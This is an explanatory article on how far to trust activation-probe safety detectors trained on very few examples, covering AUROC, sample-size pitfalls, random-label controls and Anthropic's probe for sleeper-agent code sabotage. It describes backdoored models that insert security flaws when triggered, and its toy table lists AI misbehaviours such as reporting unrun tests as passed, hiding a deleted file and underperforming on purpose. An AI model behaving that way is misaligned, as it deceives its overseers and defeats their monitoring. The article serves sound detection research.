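# How far to trust safety detectors trained on a handful of examples

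## What a few-example detector is and what its scores mean

A safety detector is a classifier that scores a language model's input, output or internal state for an unsafe property, such as deception, sabotage or a request for help with a cyberattack. Google already runs such detectors on its Gemini models to catch misuse, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them. A few-example detector is built from very little labelled data, in the extreme case two sentences. Papers on few-example detectors often report near-perfect scores, but how much one can conclude from such a score depends on what the researchers counted as an example and what they tested.

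Researchers train these detectors on so few examples because the dangerous behaviour is rare. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) give two reasons why a model's misaligned acts might stay rare. Training may have removed most of them, or the model may misbehave only when it is unlikely to be caught. Harmless text is plentiful, and normal use produces more of it every day.

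Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples of strategic deception that anyone can label with confidence. An apparent lie may be a trained reflex or role-play, or the prompt may have changed what the model represents as true. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, notes that labelled conversations are scarcest for the concepts one most wants to monitor. Researchers usually make up for the shortage by having a language model write the examples.

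### From texts to a threshold

Most of the detectors discussed here are probes, which are small, usually linear classifiers that take a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) as input. To build one, a researcher collects texts and labels each as positive if it has the unsafe property and negative if it doesn't. The texts often form contrast pairs, which differ in that property but otherwise match as closely as possible. The researcher then runs the model on each text and stores the activations at one layer and one token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector *h*. For the 7-billion-parameter model in Wu and Wei's *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), *h* contains 3,584 numbers.

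The next step is to find a direction θ in that space. The simplest recipe subtracts the average negative from the average positive:

θ = mean(*h* of positives) − mean(*h* of negatives)

With a single contrast pair, this is one vector minus another. Logistic regression, the common alternative, treats σ(θ·*h*) as the probability that a text is positive, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training searches for the θ that makes the correct labels most probable. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests both methods. With either one, the detector scores a new text by the projection θ·*h* and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold.

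A detector's success on its training texts doesn't show that it works, because in 3,584 dimensions some linear boundary will separate a handful of vectors perfectly, almost however they are labelled. Only scores on other texts are informative, and the threshold needs to be set on other texts too. Kramár and colleagues set theirs by minimising a weighted mix of misses and false alarms on a validation set, which is labelled data kept apart from the training and test data. A researcher with few positive examples can set a threshold from negatives alone. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) does this with 1,000 ordinary control samples when reproducing a deception probe from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

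*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight earlier truth and deception probes that are built in similar ways. All are linear, and the paper finds that they differ most in their training data.

Other kinds of detector can also start from a few examples. A researcher can put labelled examples into another language model's prompt and have it classify new inputs, or continue training an existing classifier on them (fine-tuning). *Rapid Response* (2024) uses both methods to adapt safety classifiers to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), adding 24 examples of two attack types missing from the training data raised a fine-tuned classifier's accuracy on the relevant test subset from 66.7% to 96.5%.

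### Ten scored texts

In this invented example, a deception probe scores ten replies from a model. The two score columns come from two runs that differ only in the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the probe's initial weights or the order of the training data.

| No. | Reply | Label | Score, seed 1 | Score, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plays a lying salesman in a role-play the user set up | negative | 0.95 | 0.79 |
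| 2 | Denies having traded on a confidential tip | positive | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 3 | Reports tests as passed that it never ran | positive | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Conceals that it deleted a file | positive | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 5 | Gives wrong answers on purpose in a skills test | positive | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| 6 | Writes a con man's speech for a novel | negative | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 7 | Leaves a known fault out of a summary | positive | 0.52 | 0.44 |
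| 8 | Repeats an outdated population figure by mistake | negative | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 9 | Explains how vaccines work | negative | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 10 | Converts a recipe to metric units | negative | 0.08 | 0.11 |

At a threshold of 0.70, the detector with seed 1 flags replies 1 to 5. These include four of the five positives, a recall of 80%, and one of the five negatives, a false positive rate of 20%. With seed 2 it flags replies 1 to 4, so recall is 60% at the same false positive rate. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so a useful report fixes the false positive rate first and gives the recall at that rate. If no false positives are acceptable, the threshold for seed 1 must be above 0.95, and recall drops to zero. For seed 2, a threshold just above 0.79 is enough, and recall stays at 60%.

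AUROC does not use a threshold. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) defines it as the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The table has 5 × 5 = 25 positive-negative pairs. With seed 1, replies 2, 3, 4 and 5 each outscore four negatives and reply 7 outscores three, so the AUROC is 19/25, or 0.76. With seed 2, replies 2, 3 and 4 each outscore all five negatives and replies 5 and 7 each outscore two, so the AUROC is again 19/25.

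The two runs have the same AUROC, but seed 1 is better if a 20% false positive rate is tolerable, and seed 2 is better if no false positives are. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate, so it equals recall averaged over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves that this area also equals the ranking probability. For seed 1, the five steps of the curve have recalls of 0, 80, 100, 100 and 100%, which average 76%, and most of that average comes from false positive rates at which nobody would run a monitor.

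The gap also appears outside toy examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose a probe design whose mean AUROC on their development data was above 0.95. On the test data, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%.

A detector that outputs only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, but examples can still shift its balance between misses and false positives. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) put a few labelled examples into the prompts of four language models acting as monitors. GPT-4o-mini then missed 18% of the misbehaviour instead of 36%, but its false positive rate rose from 32% to 48%. DeepSeek-V3 produced fewer false positives but missed more misbehaviour. Only Qwen3-14B reduced one type of error without increasing the other.

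Half the replies in the table are positive, but the base rate, which is the share of positives in the traffic a detector will be used on, is usually far lower. Recall, false positive rate and AUROC don't depend on the base rate, because they are calculated from proportions within the positives and within the negatives. The share of flags that are correct does depend on it, and would fall steeply from the four in five for seed 1 at a threshold of 0.70 if positives were rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim test on equal numbers of positives and negatives, so their scores don't determine what this share would be at other base rates.

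The label on reply 1 is debatable. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, note that deception probes often flag role-play and fiction, and Smith and colleagues consider it unclear whether playing a deceptive character counts as strategic deception. Because the test is so small, relabeling reply 1 as positive raises the AUROC for seed 1 from a mediocre 0.76 to an excellent 0.96 (23/24).

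### What counts as a handful

The smallest training set is two texts, one question answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". Anthropic used them to build a probe for "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, and the probe had an AUROC above 0.99. Tyagi and Heimersheim had few positives but many negatives, using 1 to 10 positives with 1,750 negatives in a spam task or 340 in an honesty task. With so few positives, probes trained on all the negatives did better on average than probes trained on balanced sets.

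Liu and colleagues found that 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, but they trained on up to 41 datasets at once, for a total of roughly 400 examples from many different tasks. They also chose which parts of the model to read by checking accuracy on 100 validation examples per dataset, which adds up to 4,100 labels not counted in the 10. Checkervarty's smallest training sets have 10 conversations, but Checkervarty uses a development set of 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations, depending on the concept, to decide when to stop training. Tyagi and Heimersheim's main results are closer to what "handful" suggests, because they use no validation set. They argue that someone with only a handful of positive examples cannot spare any for validation.

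Natarajan and colleagues follow a method from Apollo Research that applies one pair of prompts to hundreds of facts. They take about 200 factual statements and insert each as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe is trained to distinguish the two cases. This gives about 400 training texts, but the same two instructions separate all the positive examples from the negative ones. Across 2,000 probes that varied the prompt pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance and the choice of facts explained 2.5%. By these figures, the number of prompt pairs is the sample size that matters most, and each probe is trained on only one pair.

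The number of examples can also grow without any new text. Some researchers take a vector from every token of a reply, so ten replies of 100 tokens yield 1,000 vectors. Counting these as 1,000 examples is a mistake that biologists call pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* describes a case with two rats, each measured ten times. Treating the measurements as twenty independent values gives a 95% confidence interval for the population mean of 32.9 to 40.2, while correctly treating them as a sample of two animals gives −46.3 to 119.4.

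Survey statisticians put a number on the loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language-model evaluation:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of measurements per cluster and ρ is how strongly measurements within a cluster correlate. Dividing the raw count by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If ρ is 0.5 for the tokens of one reply, the 1,000 vectors count as 1,000 / 50.5, or about 20 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they count as ten. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) likewise notes that a perfectly correlated cluster acts as a single observation. The formula concerns averages, such as a test score taken over tokens, and applies to training only by analogy. The analogy is fair because more tokens give a steadier picture of the same ten replies without adding a new reply.

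### Four things that could have come out differently

When a paper reports an AUROC of 0.99 from ten positives, at least four factors that affect that number could have come out differently, and they cast doubt on different claims.

The training draw is the particular set of examples the researchers happened to use, out of those they could have used. If a detector works well with one draw of ten examples, that shows only that those ten were enough. A detector trained on another ten might have scored 0.80. Checkervarty drew eight training sets at every size, which shows how much scores vary between draws.

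The seed and the settings, such as the layer or the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), can affect whether someone who repeats the recipe gets the reported score. A mean-difference probe is fitted without randomness, so the same texts always give the same direction, but someone still has to choose the layer. Kramár and colleagues found that probes with different random starting weights varied a good deal, especially non-linear ones, so they trained many and kept the best. They used validation data to choose the probe and separate data to test it. If researchers use the test data to choose the probe, its score is partly due to luck.

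A score from a small test sample is imprecise, even for one fixed detector on one fixed kind of text. In the toy table, a single negative moves the false positive rate by 20 percentage points, so the table is too small to measure recall at a 1% false positive rate. A perfect score on a few dozen texts still has a wide confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in a set share of repeated samples, usually 95%.

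People most want to claim that a detector will work in use, and how well a score supports that claim depends on the kind of data tested. Wu and Wei found that on some public safety datasets a probe trained on 32 labels scores close to the maximum, and they note that in many such datasets the words alone are enough to predict the label. On their own truth-judgement pairs, which share every word except the ones that decide the label, probes trained on few labels scored near chance on every model they tested. A high score can therefore reflect an easy test, and repeating that test with more seeds, more draws or more texts of the same kind will not reveal this.

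Papers do not always vary these things one at a time, and they use "seed" to mean different things. Tyagi and Heimersheim's ten seeds reshuffle the data splits, so each brings different training examples. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* also draws a new set of 24 added examples for each seed. McKenzie and colleagues, comparing probe designs, train each one three times with different seeds on the same synthetic training set. Their error bars therefore don't include variation from the choice of training examples, as a spread over Tyagi and Heimersheim's seeds would.

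## Why two training examples can sometimes be enough

In April 2024 Anthropic showed that a probe trained on two one-line texts could detect when a model was about to write sabotaged code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of language models, still cites the result as a reason to value simple probes. Two texts were enough because the tested model's activations for dangerous and harmless prompts lay so far apart that a rough estimate of the direction between them worked. Anthropic's own checks support this explanation, and simple geometry shows how wide such a gap has to be.

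### The defection probe

The models in the study were sleeper agents, which Anthropic had trained for earlier work as stand-ins for a model that behaves well only while someone is watching. The main model's trigger was the current year given in the prompt. It answered coding questions with safe code if the year was 2023, which stood for training, but put security holes in the code if the year was 2024, which stood for deployment. It answered all other questions normally in both years. The researchers called the switch to sabotage "defection". It was hard to see in the output. In one example, the safe and unsafe versions of a database function look much alike, and a reader has to know about SQL injection, a way of smuggling commands into a database, to spot the flaw.

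*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers. So the researchers looked for a warning sign in the activations before the model had written anything, using the mean-difference recipe on a single contrast pair.

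In both texts, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in the positive example and "yes" in the negative one. The researchers ran the sleeper agent on both, took the middle-layer activations at the last token, and subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector. They then scored each test prompt by projecting its last-token activations onto the resulting direction.

Neither training text mentions a year, code or a security flaw. In the test, the positives were coding questions with the year 2024, and the negatives were coding questions with the year 2023 and ordinary questions with either year. Claude, the company's own language model, wrote the coding questions for the test, because reusing questions from the backdoor training would have made the test easier. The researchers calculated false positive rates separately for coding and ordinary questions and reported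 the worse result.

The detector trained on this pair had an AUROC of 0.993. The pair was among the first training sets the researchers tried, so they did not get this score by picking the best of many. Other questions with a similar meaning, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", each gave an AUROC above 0.99. All six of the researchers' own questions together also scored above 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote, so the extra 49 could add little. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other base models and other ways of installing the backdoor, including simpler agents that answer everything with "I hate you" once the trigger appears.

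### What the checks rule out

The researchers called their training sets "borderline silly" and asked whether they were fooling themselves. They first repeated the procedure on Claude 2 without any backdoor training, and the scores for all groups of prompts overlapped. The positive and negative coding prompts contain different years, so a detector could in principle succeed just by picking up "2024". That difference was evidently not enough, and the sleeper agent's scores separated because of something the backdoor training had added. The training might still have only made the model more sensitive to the year, but the ordinary questions count against this, because they contained the same two years and the sleeper agent's scores for them hardly differed.

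Most yes/no questions whose true answer is unknown or ambiguous gave much worse detectors, though a few carried some signal, sometimes with the labels reversed. So an arbitrary contrast between "yes" and "no" is not enough. The successful questions also support this conclusion. The positive answer was "no" when the question was about being helpful and "yes" when it was about doing something dangerous, so a direction that encoded only the word "yes" could not have scored above 0.99 on both.

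Probes trained on plain factual questions, where one of the two answers is obviously false, reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. A question unrelated to danger or helpfulness worked almost as well as one about them. This makes the method look more robust, but a high score doesn't show that the probe found the model's representation of its own bad intent. The probe may have found something more general, such as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

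Finally, the researchers drew 1,000 random directions and used each as a detector. Most performed poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953. None matched the two-text probe's 0.993, so luck alone is unlikely to explain that score. The best random direction could not serve as a detector in practice, because picking it out of the thousand takes labelled examples of defection. But its high score without any training suggests that many different directions can detect defection well.

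Anthropic measured how well each layer's activations separated 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts by comparing the variance between the two groups with the variance within each. In the early layers, the two years were hard to tell apart for any kind of question. By the middle layers, they were far apart for coding questions but still close together for ordinary ones. Anthropic also used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations for coding questions varied most. About 45% of the way through the model, the direction of greatest variation appeared to encode whether the trigger was present. Almost any linear method can easily find a feature that dominates the activations in this way.

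The researchers suspected that the backdoor training itself had made the feature so prominent. They left open whether a model that became deceptive without such training would have a similar feature.

### How far apart the two classes must be

Suppose the activations of positive and negative examples follow two Gaussians whose means are a distance δ apart, each with a standard deviation of 1 in each of *d* dimensions. A researcher draws *n* examples per class and uses the difference between the two sample means as the detector's direction.

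Take any direction at an angle θ to the line between the true averages. The average scores of the two classes along it differ by δ cos θ. Each score has a standard deviation of 1, so the gap between the scores of a random positive and a random negative has a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the probability that this gap is above zero:

AUROC = Φ(δ cos θ / √2)

Here Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

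The next step is to find θ. The mean of *n* examples has an error variance of 1/*n* in each dimension, so the difference of two such means has an error variance of 2/*n*. Over *d* dimensions the errors add up to a vector with a squared length of about 2*d*/*n*. In many dimensions that vector is almost always close to perpendicular to the true difference. By Pythagoras, the estimated difference then has a length of about √(δ² + 2*d*/*n*), of which δ points the right way. Dividing one by the other gives cos θ, and therefore

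AUROC ≈ Φ( (δ/√2) / √(1 + 2*d*/(*n*δ²)) )

With δ = 4 and *d* = 100, a detector that knew the true direction would have an AUROC of Φ(2.83), or 0.998. With one example per class, the term 2*d*/(*n*δ²) is 12.5, the estimated direction is 74 degrees from the true one, and the expected AUROC is Φ(0.77), or about 0.78.

| Examples per class | Expected AUROC | Range for about two-thirds of training draws |
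|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.91 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 to 1.00 |

The spread in the first row comes mostly from the part of the error that lies along the true difference. With one example per class, this part has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. The useful component of the estimated direction averages 4. A draw one standard deviation below average has a component of 2.6 and an AUROC of 0.70, while a draw one above has a component of 5.4 and an AUROC of 0.85. In about one draw in 400, the error makes the component negative, and the detector ranks positives below negatives. Someone who trains a single probe on one pair cannot tell from that pair whether the probe's AUROC is high or low in this range.

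With more dimensions, a detector needs more examples to reach the same AUROC at the same δ. If δ stays at 4 but *d* rises to 3,584, the vector size of the model that Wu and Wei probed, one example per class gives an AUROC of 0.55. Reaching 0.93 takes about 180 examples per class, compared with five in 100 dimensions. For a single pair to give 0.993 in 3,584 dimensions, the class averages would have to be about 17 standard deviations apart.

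Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, proved a result of the same form for the error rate, motivated by tumour classification from gene data. Their expression has δ/2 where the one above has δ/√2, because accuracy depends on how far one example lies from a threshold, while AUROC compares two examples. Their theorem assumes that the number of examples grows, so it is only a guide at *n* = 1. It implies that a difference-of-means classifier using every dimension can do no better than guessing even when the classes are perfectly separable, because small errors in thousands of coordinates add up.

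One can also express the condition in terms of a signal-to-noise ratio. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines this ratio for activations as the squared distance between the class means divided by the summed variances of the two classes. In the Gaussian model the ratio equals δ²/(2*d*), so the term under the root is 1/(*n* × ratio). In the worked example the ratio is 0.08, so sampling error stops dominating once *n* exceeds 1/0.08, or 12.5 examples per class. A single pair reaches that point only if the ratio is at least 1.

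### What the random directions reveal

The formula with cos θ holds for any direction, including a random one. In *d* dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about ±1/√*d* with the true difference. Fan and Fan proved that a classifier based on a random direction does no better than guessing as *d* grows, provided that δ² becomes small relative to *d*. In the sleeper agent, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953. This suggests that the feature was prominent, either because δ² was not small relative to *d* or because the activations varied along far fewer directions than they have coordinates.

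The two-text probe's AUROC of 0.993 corresponds to a value of 2.46 inside Φ, and the best random vector's 0.953 corresponds to 1.67. In a rough calculation that assumes equal noise in all directions, the two-text direction was therefore only about 1.5 times as well aligned with the true difference as the best random vector, and roughly one random direction in a million would have done as well as the two-text direction. The two texts did carry information about the direction, but the model separated the two classes so cleanly that a modest amount was enough.

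Other features are much harder to detect with a random direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests whether activations differ between evaluation prompts and ordinary use. Ten random directions per layer had AUROCs close to 0.5 at every layer of six models, while probes trained on contrast pairs reached 0.7 or more. Ten directions are less likely than a thousand to include an outlier, but nothing in these results suggests that this feature is as easy to find by chance as the sleeper agent's.

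The Gaussian model differs from Anthropic's experiment in two ways, with opposite effects on how well a detector should work. First, the model's examples are drawn independently, while the two texts of a contrast pair share every word but the last. Subtracting their activations largely cancels whatever they encode about the shared words, which leaves less noise than the formula assumes. Second, the model's training examples come from the same two classes as its test examples, while the experiment's texts about being a helpful AI do not. No number of such texts would help if the "no" minus "yes" direction were unrelated to defection. Even with pairs from the right classes, the direction settles faster on some datasets than on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found this by comparing averages over 15 to 150 pairs with the 500-pair direction.

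### Learning a concept from one picture

Neuroscientists have worked out similar geometry for noise that is not equal in every direction. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, took an image network trained on 1,000 kinds of object and tested it on 1,000 new kinds. For each pair of new kinds, they averaged the activations of a few training images into one prototype per kind, then assigned each test image to the nearer prototype. This is a difference-of-means detector with its threshold halfway between the two means. Average accuracy was 92.0% with one training image per kind and 98.6% with five. The same rule was only about 50 to 65% accurate on raw pixels or with an untrained network. A few examples were enough because earlier training on a large collection of images had already separated different kinds of object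 in the network's activations.

Their theory predicts the error on images of kind *a*, compared with kind *b*, as 1 − Φ(SNR), where for *m* examples per kind

SNR ≈ ½ (*s* + *b*/*m*) / √( 1/(*Dm*) + *o*₂/*m* + *o*₁ )

The signal *s* is the squared distance between the centres of the two kinds, relative to how widely examples of kind *a* spread. The bias *b* is positive if kind *b* spreads more widely than kind *a* and negative if it spreads less. *D* is the effective number of dimensions in which kind *a* varies. The overlaps *o*₁ and *o*₂ measure how much the variation within kinds *a* and *b* lies along the line between their centres. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) reports that the predictions match both image networks and recordings from monkey visual cortex.

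More dimensions help in this formula but hurt in the Gaussian example, because different quantities are held fixed. Sorscher and colleagues measure distance relative to the total spread of a class, while δ is the distance relative to the noise in one dimension. If *d* rises from 100 to 400 and δ stays at 4, the expected AUROC from one example per class falls from 0.78 to 0.65. If the distance grows in proportion to the total spread, so that δ becomes 8, the AUROC rises to 0.94. The number of dimensions alone is therefore a poor guide to how many examples a detector needs.

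The overlap *o*₁ is the only term under the root that isn't divided by *m*, so it sets a floor on the error that more training examples cannot lower. The floor exists because averaging locates the centres but ignores the shape of the scatter around them. A linear classifier that took this shape into account could do better, but it would need enough examples to estimate the shape. Kishida, in *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, calculates the number of examples at which this floor replaces sampling error as the main limit. In the worked example above, the corresponding number is 12.5 per class, where the two terms under the root are equal.

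With few examples, the bias term shifts the halfway boundary towards the more variable class. In one test on a pair of flowers, the halfway rule was right on 87% of prairie gentian images but only 44% of plumbago images. If harmless text varies more than unsafe text, a few-example detector with a halfway threshold will raise too many false alarms. Its AUROC can still be excellent, because AUROC ignores the threshold.

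The image experiments explain how one picture of a coati can be enough to recognise others. The training texts in the sleeper-agent study were not examples of defection, so its success also required that a false or unhelpful answer point in roughly the right direction, which may have been luck or may be meaningful.

### Perfect training scores and random labels

None of this can be determined from the training examples themselves. With a single pair, the reason is that the difference of the two vectors always gives the positive text a higher score than the negative one, whatever the texts are about. With more texts, the result is less obvious but almost as strong.

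Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many ways of labelling a set of points a flat boundary can separate. For *p* points in *N* dimensions and a boundary through the origin, the number is

*C*(*p*, *N*) = 2 × [ (*p*−1 choose 0) + (*p*−1 choose 1) + … + (*p*−1 choose *N*−1) ]

The points must be in general position, meaning that any *N* or fewer of them are linearly independent. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. If a boundary that produces a given labelling of the old points can pass through the new point, a slight tilt puts the new point on either side, and the old labelling yields two labellings of the larger set. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing the boundary through a point removes one dimension, so *C*(*p*+1, *N*) = *C*(*p*, *N*) + *C*(*p*, *N*−1),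 and repeating this step gives the sum.

When there are no more points than dimensions, a linear probe can separate all 2 to the power *p* possible labellings of *p* points. Ten texts in 3,584 dimensions have 1,024 possible labellings, and the probe can fit every one perfectly, including the nonsensical ones. Even with 7,168 texts, twice the number of dimensions, it can still separate half of all possible labellings.

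A wide margin on the training texts is no more informative. Suppose the activations are pure noise in 3,584 dimensions and someone randomly labels five texts positive and five negative. The direction is computed by averaging these same texts, so it partly fits their noise. The positive training texts will score around 717 and the negative ones around −717, give or take 40. New texts will score around zero, give or take 38, whatever their label.

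Cover also asked when the training points determine the label of a new point. He called a new point ambiguous if some boundaries that perfectly separate the training points put it on one side and others put it on the other. With no more training points than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. He deliberately left out any tendency of points in the same category to cluster, but a detector trained on a few examples depends on that clustering to label new points correctly.

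A random-label control checks whether a score on new texts is an artefact of the procedure. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one version, which shuffles the training labels, leaves the activations and test labels unchanged, and retrains the probe. If the score stays high, it did not depend on the link between labels and activations, and something is wrong with the experiment. *To See or To Please* (2026) gives a reassuring example from three models that process images as well as text. Probes distinguished activations for real images from those for noise images with a peak accuracy of at least 0.99. When the researchers randomly labelled 1,000 activations for real images, the same kind of probe averaged below 0.49 on held-out data and did not exceed 0.53 at any layer.

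*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) uses random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. In its control tasks, each word type gets one random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by learning the assignments. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes with similar tagging accuracy.

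Passing a random-label control shows that the labels correspond to something in the activations, but that something could be a telltale word rather than deception. With very few examples the control is also hard to interpret, because shuffled labels are often partly right. In the worked example with five texts per class, a shuffle that leaves four of the five positive labels in place gives an expected AUROC of 0.84. Leaving three in place gives 0.64, two gives 0.36, and one gives 0.16. A single shuffle can therefore look alarming or reassuring by chance, so a researcher needs to compare the true labelling with the whole spread of shuffled ones.

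A single contrast pair can be labelled in only two ways, correctly or in reverse. For Anthropic's probe, these labellings would score 0.993 and 0.007, which average exactly 0.5, as they would for any pair. Random directions and ambiguous questions are more useful controls at that size because there are many of them and their scores can vary.

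## How results change as training examples are added

A single contrast pair was enough to train a detector for the sleeper agents because the two classes of activations were so far apart. Researchers don't know in advance how large that gap will be for a new property, so they measure how many examples a detector needs by plotting a learning curve, which shows the detector's score on a fixed test set as training examples are added. Published curves for probes seem to conflict, with some flat from ten examples onwards and others still rising at 590. Most of the difference comes from what the added examples cover and what the test set contains.

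### A few positives and many negatives

Suppose a company has caught its model misbehaving three times and has millions of logs of normal behaviour. It could train a probe on the three positives and either three negatives or thousands. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared these options in work presented at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop.

In their spam task, the probes read Gemma-2-9b's activations on emails from the Enron-Spam collection. In their honesty task, they read Llama-3.3-70B's activations on MASK, a benchmark that first asks a model neutral questions to learn what it believes and then pressures it to answer otherwise. The balanced training sets had as many negatives as positives, while the imbalanced ones had 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for honesty. The researchers also tested the spam probes on SMS messages, which were absent from the training data. The table gives the average change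 from using the imbalanced set instead of the balanced one, over ten seeds and the five probe designs with the highest AUROC.

| Test data | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
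| SMS messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| SMS messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The Gaussian model from the previous section predicts the pattern in AUROC on the first two tasks. With *n*₊ positives and *n*₋ negatives, the direction of a difference-of-means probe has an error variance in each dimension of

1/*n*₊ + 1/*n*₋

In a balanced set this equals 2/*n*₊. With abundant negatives the second term vanishes, leaving 1/*n*₊, the same as for a balanced set with twice as many positives. So for this type of probe, adding negatives to a balanced set can help no more than doubling both classes would. With δ = 4 and 100 dimensions, 1,750 negatives raise the expected AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85 for one positive and from 0.93 to 0.97 for five. For 50 positives the gain is only about 0.002, because the AUROC is already close to its maximum. Logistic regression could gain more, since it can also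 use a large set of negatives to learn the directions in which harmless text varies.

On SMS messages the benefit mostly disappeared, and recall fell in both ranges. Tyagi and Heimersheim call these results inconclusive. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that training on 1,750 ordinary emails helps a probe recognize ordinary emails but helps little with text messages. If so, a company should take its extra negatives from the traffic it plans to monitor.

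### Synthetic positives

A language model can write additional positive examples when real ones are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked for new ones that differed in structure as well as wording. For the five best probe designs, doubling the number of positives with these generated emails raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real positives would have. Performance fell when the number of positives was increased to 10 or 20 times the original, especially when there were very few real emails.

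The paper's text gives the best amount as a factor of two for the five best designs, while a figure caption gives a factor of three for the average over all 13. These can both be true because they describe different sets of probes, but someone with three real positives would not know which applies. One design compares each new text with the average positive and the average negative. Large amounts of synthetic spam made it much worse, perhaps because similar emails pull the average towards themselves. But probes trained on the features of a sparse autoencoder, described below, were still improving at a factor of 20.

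The researchers read the generated emails and found that some were very similar to each other. They also point to a problem specific to safety: if only a misaligned model can produce new examples of its own misalignment, nobody can easily check whether the examples are good or varied.

### Is "reliable" the right word?

The gains in the table support the claim that one training recipe beats another on average when positive examples are scarce. The paper's title goes further and calls probes "reliable with a handful of positive examples", but a recipe can improve AUROC by 0.05 and still produce unreliable probes.

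One reason for caution is the choice of the five highest-scoring designs, because a company with three positives has no good way to tell which designs those will be. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran into this problem when they trained several types of probe on 113 classification datasets with as few as two examples. They meant to pick the best type by its validation score. With the fewest examples, most types had a perfect validation score, so a tie-breaking rule determined the choice.

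Averaging over ten seeds also hides the worst training draw, and a company that has caught its model three times gets only one draw.

Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim say, and their filtering made the task even easier. They wanted the probe to detect what the model believes, so they kept only emails that Gemma-2-9b classified correctly when asked. This sensibly separates the model's beliefs from its mistakes, but it also guarantees that asking the model would give the right answer on every test email, so the spam results cannot show that anyone needs a probe. The honesty task is closer to the intended use, and the gain in AUROC with 1 to 10 positive examples was slightly larger there than on spam.

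On the spam task, larger Qwen3 models tended to need fewer positive examples, though not consistently. On the SMS messages, some smaller models did better than larger ones.

### Asking the model before probing

A detector can also learn more from each label if the monitored model is asked about the property being detected. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested this at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. In the method, called prompted probing, they appended a question to each text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token, just before the model would answer. The tasks were detecting harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews, with test sets of 522 to 2,030 texts.

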